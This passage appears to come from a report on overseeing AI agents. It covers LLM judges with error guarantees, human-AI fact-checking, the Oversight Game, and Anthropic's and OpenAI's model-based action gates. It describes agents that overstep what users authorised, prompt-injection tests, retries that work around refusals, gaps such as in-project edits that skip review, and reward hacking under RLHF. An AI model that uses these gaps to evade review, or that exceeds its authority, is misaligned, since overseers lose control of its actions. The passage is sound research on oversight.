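4. From this count, the developer calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for luck in the sample.
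5. The developer lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper bound exceeds 10%.

Suppose 200 cases are above a threshold and the judge gets 10 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, and the upper bound is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge decides 300 cases and gets 25 wrong. The observed rate of 8.3% is still below 10%, but the upper bound is about 10.8%, so the developer keeps the higher threshold.

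This guarantee holds even if the judge's confidence levels are not calibrated, but poor confidence estimates leave the judge with fewer cases to decide. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 greatly overestimated its agreement with people, with an expected calibration error of about 0.22 on one set of chatbot replies. They reduced this to about 0.10 by having the model predict several people's answers separately, each from a few examples of that person's choices, and averaging the predictions. The judge's confidence is then lower when the predicted answers differ. To save money, they also used cheaper models first and moved to GPT-4 only when those were not confident enough.

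They repeated the test on 1,000 random divisions of each dataset into labelled and new cases. The table compares the method with simpler uses of GPT-4, with targets of 90% agreement on summaries and 85% on chatbot replies.

| Method | Summaries decided | Tests meeting the 90% target | Chatbot replies decided | Tests meeting the 85% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
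| Take GPT-4's confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Fit GPT-4's threshold without an upper bound | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Jung and colleagues' method | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

People also tended to agree less on the cases the judge left undecided. On average, 81.5% of people shared the majority's view in those cases, compared with 90.2% in the cases it decided.

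The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample from the same source as the new ones, and that errors generally become more common as the threshold falls. Jung and colleagues mildly violated the first assumption by setting the threshold with replies from one group of chatbots and testing it on replies from other chatbots. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time. This test was much less demanding than Road Runner, where a program was effectively searching for the classifier's mistakes.

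Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average across the cases the model decides. If deletions are 1% of an assistant's actions, the model could misjudge every deletion and still agree with people 99% of the time. A sample of 500 cases is also too small when errors could cause severe harm. Even if the model made no errors in that sample, the upper bound on its error rate would still be about 0.46%, four times the 0.11% at which the assistant should start asking an attentive manager. Lowering the bound to 0.11% would take roughly 2,070 labelled cases without an error. The method is therefore better suited to rating ordinary outputs than to approving irreversible actions.

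### Whether the person does better

Passing uncertain cases to people improves decisions only if people do better on those cases than the AI does. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate, and the researchers compared the answers with verdicts from carefully selected raters.

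The AI rater searched the web, collected evidence and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the confidence level. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual participants recruited online were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time.

The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of them, while the participants' majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Using the majority verdict for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The participants were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because their verdicts replaced the AI's only on this 15% of sentences, where they were more accurate.

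Jain and colleagues then showed participants different parts of the AI's work. An earlier Google DeepMind report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had warned that people might always defer to an AI that gave them the answer with a persuasive explanation, and the experiment found over-reliance of this kind. When participants saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time on uncertain sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. On sentences the AI had got wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people without help, even when they also saw the AI's low confidence level.

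Showing participants the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Where the AI was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who saw arguments for both verdicts did no better than those without help, possibly because they had too much text to read. The majority vote of participants who saw the evidence was 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

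Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since the experiment was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round, participants without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Passing uncertain cases to them still helped, and the combined system reached 90.3%. But showing them evidence, the most successful display in the first round, no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers therefore need to retest both the display and the threshold as people improve.

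The team also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. Setting the threshold on a separate sample, as Jung and colleagues do, would avoid this. Factual accuracy is also easier to check than approval, because evidence on the web can settle many of the questions.

Still, the results support giving the office manager facts about the drafts instead of the assistant's opinion that they are outdated. That opinion is least reliable in the cases the assistant is unsure about, which are the ones she receives.

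### Learning when to ask and when to check

In these methods, the developer sets a threshold and a person reviews the cases they receive. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead has both sides learn. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action. A separate control program chooses whether to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same time the person chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee".

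| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

The human can intervene only if the agent has asked. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study when an agent would accept oversight voluntarily, in settings where forcing it to stop would be impractical or impossible. A gate doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to ask.

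Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which the AI's preference for acting alone is safe for the human. Each side's value is the total reward it expects over time. The theorem assumes that the two values share a part, Φ, and that each side's own choices affect its value only through Φ. If the AI gains by acting alone instead of asking, Φ must have risen. The human then can't be worse off, as long as the rest of the human's value does not fall when the AI asks less. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both sides the same reward, but this makes the theorem almost trivial, because anything that benefits one side then benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also show that if the two rewards differ slightly, any loss to the human is limited. None of this establishes that a real agent and a real person have such closely matched interests.

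In the experiments, both sides lost points for each unsafe action, question and check. Training therefore weighed the harm that asking and checking could prevent against the penalties for doing so. In a small grid world, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and checking. If we ignore later consequences and assume that a check always prevents the harm, asking and checking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

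The agent in the grid world had learned an efficient route before the researchers placed lava across it. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. The agent still reached its goal, and the share of unsafe outcomes fell from about 15% to zero during training. The rates at which the agent asked and the human checked fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

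Overman and Bayati then adapted 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools to carry out vague instructions, such as a request to place a first trade that doesn't give an amount. They trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one to decide when to ask and the other to play the human. At steps marked as risky in the scenarios, the first model asked 99.4% of the time and the second checked 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

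No people took part, and the model playing the human didn't get tired or misread requests. The scenarios also specified the chance and severity of harm at each risky step, so both models could learn from penalties for simulated accidents. With real people, many of those penalties would follow real harm, and harm that nobody noticed, like the loss of the report, would bring no penalty.

The theorems do not rule out a bad outcome in which the AI never asks and the human always trusts. If the human always trusts, asking incurs a penalty and changes nothing, so the AI does better by never asking. If the AI never asks, checking is equally pointless, so the human does better by always trusting. Neither can do better by changing alone, even if the AI keeps taking unsafe actions. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement with as little oversight as possible exists whenever safety is achievable,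 but not that learning will always find it. In their grid-world simulations, the AI initially asked and the human initially checked about half the time, which gave them many chances to discover that oversight helped. An AI that learns alongside someone who already approves every prompt would have far fewer chances.

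## Letting the model approve an agent's actions

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI responded to approval fatigue by having a language model take over most permission decisions in their coding agents. Anthropic at first offered its version, auto mode, only on Team plans and with an administrator's consent, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains its design and reports early results.

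Auto mode and Auto-review both gate an agent's actions with a language model prompted with rules. They use those rules and what the user has typed in the session to predict whether the user would approve an action, without a record of the user's past decisions.

### Which actions the model reviews

Auto mode sends only some of an agent's actions to its classifier. Claude Code lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has specifically pre-approved. It also lets through edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo those with version control software. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations outside the project. When a user turns auto mode on, Claude Code suspends any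 pre-approval broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the classifier.

Codex works without review inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit files in chosen folders and run local commands but has no network access by default. To do anything outside those limits, it has to request permission, and Auto-review answers in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes this as changing the reviewer without giving the agent new permissions.

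Suppose the office manager gave each agent the shared folder to work in and asked it to tidy up. In auto mode, a shell command to delete the 60 drafts would go to the classifier. In Codex, the same deletion would normally go ahead without review because the folder is inside the sandbox. The sandbox protects only what is outside it, so it wouldn't protect her colleague's report, which is in the folder.

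### What the reviewer sees and what counts as consent

The two systems give their reviewers different information, and they stop a persistent agent at different points.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Text the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools |
| Further information | Selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public | Read-only checks, which the reviewer rarely makes |
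| After a refusal | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way | The agent gets the reason, then finds a safer way or asks the user |
| Automatic stop | Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | Three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn of work |

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't argue it into a decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also hides the output of tools, because a file or web page may contain text written to hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Putting both kinds of text back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Anthropic also tried hiding the user's messages. The classifier then missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things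 the user had plainly requested.

This design can keep the most important fact from the classifier. If the assistant searches for other copies of the report and finds none, auto mode's classifier doesn't receive that result because it is tool output. OpenAI's reviewer would receive it, but only if the deletion came up for review.

Auto mode's rules treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. The default rules list more than 20 reasons to block an action, such as irreversible loss or weakened security, with a few narrow exceptions. By August Anthropic had added "hard denies" for actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave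 auto mode or run the command themselves.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a reviewer that can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. A user can override a refusal for one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

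Neither auto mode nor Auto-review has a rule for passing a case to a person when the reviewer is unsure. A person mostly comes in after a run of refusals, or when the agent asks for one. If auto mode reaches its refusal limit while nobody is there to answer, Claude Code ends the task. In the office manager's calculation, by contrast, the assistant should ask her about a middle range of risks and decide the rest itself.

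### Two stages, and the results from March

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages:

1. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and answers only yes or no to whether it should block the new action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, the action goes ahead.
2. If the answer is yes, the same model reads the same text again, this time with instructions to reason carefully before it decides.

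Most actions need only the first stage, which takes little compute. The second stage reviews only the actions that the first one flagged, in order to approve the harmless ones. This can reduce false blocks, but it can't catch harmful actions that the first stage let through, and it adds a false approval whenever it approves a harmful action that the first stage flagged.

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data. An overeager agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

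| | False blocks, real actions | False approvals, overeager actions | False approvals, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage, which reasons about each action, released about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage's quick check had flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. The second stage therefore accounted for more than half of the 17%.

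Anthropic's explanation of the typical miss fits this pattern. In most cases it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten project history, but mistook a loosely related request for consent. For example, a user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to a software project), and the classifier took this to cover a forced overwrite of the project's history. In other cases, it took the user's earlier approval of one similar action as consent. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every rewording it tried did more harm than good.

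A model could similarly mistake the office manager's instruction to tidy the folder for consent to delete 60 files. It could do so even if it knew the deletion was dangerous, because knowing which commands are dangerous doesn't help it judge what her instruction allows.

The 17% figure is also imprecise because the sample is small. If it stands for 9 of the 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and overeager actions that nobody noticed may be harder for both people and the classifier to recognise.

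### How often a block is right

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. At the March error rates, the classifier would block 8.3 of the dangerous actions on average and allow 1.7. It would also block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, so only about one in six of its roughly 48 blocks would be right.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of dangerous actions:

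| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

If there were 10 dangerous actions and the classifier used only its first stage, it would block nine of them and about 850 harmless actions, so about one block in 90 would be right. That is why Anthropic uses the second stage even though it leads to more false approvals.

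Auto mode spares users most of these mistaken blocks by returning each one to the agent, which usually retries once and finds another way. The dangerous actions that get through matter more, because nobody reviews them before they run. On the same assumptions, a company whose agents took 100,000 actions a day would let about 17 dangerous ones through daily.

Retries add to the risk. If an agent tried three ways of reaching the same dangerous result, and each had an independent 17% chance of approval, at least one would be approved 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and both companies instruct the agent not to look for a way around a refusal. But the calculation helps explain why both also stop an agent after three refusals in a row.

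### What OpenAI reported

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox without review. Auto-review received the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual mode would have interrupted someone for all 720. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review usually reduces interruptions by a factor of about 200, but that the ratio depends on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

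They do not report how many of the seven denials were right or how many of the 713 approvals were wrong. In a separate check, Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved. The other 0.9% are false blocks only if the users were right to approve them, and the company built the system partly because some users approve commands without understanding them.

Trębacz and colleagues measured safety largely on artificial cases because OpenAI's real traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Recall, the share of bad cases that the reviewer denied, was 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It fell to 90.2% when they added injections that deleted or tampered with data. They say the reviewer mostly allowed those because the harm was not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.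 On a harder set of complete agent runs, recall was 96.1%, but a denial at any point in the run counted as a success.

Auto-review's recall of 90.3% means it wrongly approves 9.7% of overeager actions. This figure is not comparable with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI made up its overeager cases and Anthropic collected real ones. Anthropic's classifier did three times better on artificial data leaks than on real overeager actions, although these are also different kinds of danger. Auto-review's figure also leaves out harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer is never called.

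### People compared with the classifier

A model that makes mistakes may still be an improvement if people make more of them. Anthropic published several comparisons of auto mode with manual approval when it announced the new default in August.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in the figures published in March. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, an attentive user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The users who approved 97% of prompts also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which is stronger evidence of carelessness with prompts, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

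Many users had also stopped making these decisions. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had written rules to pre-approve shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff doing something similar.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 130 said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully checked the code an agent wrote (61%) and those who didn't (67%). *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code approved more of it over time.

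To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, the rate assumed earlier for an inattentive office manager. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

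| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An inattentive person adds almost nothing as a second check. If the testers had reviewed only what the classifier allowed, and been no more careful, they would have caught six more and raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

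Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The drop fits approval fatigue, but even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so most of the failures must have had some other cause.

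The artificial setting may partly explain why the testers caught so few dangerous commands. They were not protecting their own work, and people may read more carefully when a mistake could destroy something they need. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which is the kind the classifier handles best. It typically misses dangerous commands that the user's words seem to permit. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment, and a gate that refused everything would have scored 100%. Still, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers better than users who approve prompts out of habit, but it does not show how auto mode compares with someone who reads each prompt.

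Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These users had chosen their own mode, and their reasons may explain some of the gap. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports interviews with Anthropic's customers. An engineer at Gusto, which sells payroll and other business software, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because there is more to damage, even if users review actions more carefully than the classifier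 does. The data also covers only sessions that had already been flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share of those sessions with serious harm would fall even if auto mode were no safer.

### Tests with attackers

Anthropic paid two outside organisations to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to make the improvements, but the classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set Anthropic had never seen. Testers found ways to mislead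 both companies' reviewers into approving actions they should have refused.

Trajectory Labs, the other organisation, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without these gates, the success rates were 0.09% on average for Anthropic's models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is therefore stronger evidence for Auto-review's effect than for auto mode's, because auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Anthropic model, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted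 more independent confirmation.

### Independent tests

Two independent studies tested auto mode on harder cases and found much larger gaps. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each one with their own record of what the user had authorised. Of the actions that exceeded this authorisation, 81.0% got through.

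Part of the reason is that 36.8% of actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier never receives. Anthropic assumes that dangerous actions mostly go through the shell, but agents often reached the same result by editing a file. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and 68.1% of the authorised ones, so its decisions on these requests were no better than chance.

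Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while real work contains many clear ones. They also tested the system in its first weeks, before Anthropic strengthened it. But the classifier's typical mistake occurs on vague requests, which people make all the time. The office manager's "tidy the shared folder" would fit into the test.

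*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness of most gates, which is that they judge a command by its text and not by what it does. The same command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program may delete only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in each project. A reviewer that sees only the command cannot tell which will happen.

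They used 682 coding tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm, and 102 more in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also destroyed something. Each of the 102 had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| | Coding tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
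| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Auto mode reduced harm by about a quarter on the first set. On the second, the difference was only nine tasks, which could be chance. The researchers tested auto mode's design but not Anthropic's product, because they ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and used another company's model as the agent. The runs without approval were also outside Claude Code, so part of the difference may come from the surrounding software.

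Caper, the researchers' own proposal, copies the agent's workspace, runs the command there without network access, and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the copy and tells the agent why. In one case, an instruction to update a database also deleted three of its tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking, and the reviewer blocked it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

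The comparison with Caper is fairer, since both ran inside Claude Code with the same models. In a further test, the same reviewer without the report of effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. In Caper's standard version, which includes the report, it blocked 1.0%, and harm also fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm also fell, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Better information reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other.

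A trial run can't take back a message that has already left the computer, so Caper disconnects the network. A tool may also behave differently the second time it runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran each task only once. In the shared folder, a trial deletion would give a list of the 60 missing files to the reviewer, who would still need to find out whether another copy of the report existed.

They did not test Auto-review. In its default setting, most of the harms in their tasks would have happened inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer.

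### Where the makers would keep a person

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skip all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve every action by hand. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Trębacz and colleagues add that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI uses Auto-review internally together with restricted network access, fixed rules for particular commands, and logs that its security team can search.

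Some customers don't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his programming but reads each review of a colleague's work before the agent sends it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, so users who keep a few prompts for such messages may have more attention to give each prompt.

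Anthropic made a similar choice in Claude Duet, an agent for office work that it introduced on 21 October. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that Duet asks the user before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. It will not trade securities or move money between accounts even with approval. Inc. Russia adds that the classifier that protects Claude Code also checks Duet's actions. Duet would therefore ask the office manager before deleting the drafts, which helps only if the request contains what she needs to know.

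Anthropic is also extending the auto mode default to most of its Claude apps, but its August figures all come from Claude Code. They may not apply to office work, because a folder of documents usually lacks the version control that makes unreviewed edits tolerable in programming. Office workers may also be less able than programmers to notice or repair an agent's mistakes.

### Approving finished work

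Anthropic has since extended model approval to deciding whether a finished change should become part of a team's software. It launched Claude Ship on 23 November, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026). Claude Ship can approve routine changes under a policy that the team writes in ordinary language. Within Anthropic, changes to written instructions may need no human approval once they pass automatic checks, while the riskiest changes may need approval from two people.

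ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's figures for the team that builds Claude Code. The number of changes the team accepted more than doubled between June and September, and the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. Anthropic notes that the model's review was one layer of a broader process, so the fall may have other causes. The share reversed also leaves out any mistakes the team hasn't found.

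Research on this task is less encouraging. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code written by other models, half of which were wrong. The lenient reviewers, which included four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Three OpenAI models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The reviewers had limited information, and judging whether code is correct differs from judging whether a user would permit an action. The test also did not include several agents checking one another's findings, as Claude Ship does.

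Anthropic itself warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security problems. It advises most customers to start in a mode where the model records what it would have decided but approves nothing. A team can then compare those decisions with its own before relying on them. This comparison is a fair test only if the team's members read the changes closely themselves.

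## Training an AI to earn the model's approval

Training is more likely than gating to exploit an approval model's errors, because it changes the agent to produce whatever scores highest, including outputs that score well only because the model is wrong.

Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but gets a top score by mistake. A gate that checks outputs one at a time lets through one such output in 1,000. If a developer generates 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the batch contains at least one of these bad outputs, and the developer will probably keep it. Reinforcement learning also makes bad outputs more common, because an agent that earns a high reward for one becomes more likely to produce similar ones. Claude Code stops an agent after three refusals in a row, but training requires the agent to keep trying after low scores.

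A gate's task is also easier because it only has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, whereas a reward model has to be accurate on the outputs it scores highest. Such outputs are rare in its training data, because people rated the outputs of an agent that had not yet learned to produce them.

### From comparisons to a reward

Chatbot developers commonly use a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

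1. A language model writes two responses to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices.
4. The language model writes responses to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.
5. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score when the language model moves far from its starting point.

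The third step uses the formula for people's choices that Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed. It is known as the Bradley–Terry formula, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It can also be written in terms of the gap between the two responses' scores, r(a) and r(b):

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(a) − r(b))</sup>)

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages.

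Suppose the office manager's assistant drafts two versions of its request. Version A asks to remove "60 outdated drafts", and version B lists the files and flags the report that has no other copy. An early reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.5, so it predicts a 62% chance that a person will prefer A. The person prefers B, so the fitting procedure lowers A's score and raises B's, each by a step size times 0.62, the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer. With a step size of 0.5, A's score falls to 0.69 and B's rises to 0.81, and the model now predicts a 53% chance that a person will prefer B.

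The procedure adjusts the reward model's internal settings, which also changes the scores for similar requests, so a limited number of comparisons can cover outputs that nobody has rated. It also spreads accidental patterns. If people usually preferred the longer response because it contained more information, the reward model may learn to reward length.

The penalty in the fifth step compares the probability that the trained model gives a response, π(y), with the probability the original model gave it, π₀(y):

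reward = r(y) − λ × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

If training makes a response ten times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, so with λ at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers use it to measure how far a model has moved from its starting point, in units called nats.

### How little feedback it needed

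Earlier researchers had learned rewards from people's comparisons in simple settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach work for large neural networks. The team hired contractors, gave them a one- or two-sentence description of a task, and showed them pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program attempting it. The contractors took three to five seconds on average to choose the better clip. The team had found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

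With 700 comparisons per task, programs that controlled simulated robots did nearly as well as programs trained on the task's true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, programs that played Atari games improved substantially at most of the seven games tested but often fell short of ordinary training, and the Q*bert program never learned to beat the first level. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

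People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in an Atari run, so human labour was no longer the overwhelming expense.

The same experiments produced an early example of a program exploiting its reward model. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, programs sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the program learns.

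### Measuring over-optimisation

To measure when training starts to do harm, researchers need to know the real quality of many outputs, and asking people to judge them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model's responses against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

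They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point, the gold score R followed these curves:

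Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the curve directly. The table uses invented values, with α at 1 and two values of β.

| Responses to choose from | Divergence (nats) | Quality, β = 0.2 | Quality, β = 0.3 |
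|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten responses. Quality peaks at about 1,400 responses in the third column and about 40 in the fourth, so a developer with the weaker reward model lowers quality by searching beyond that second peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

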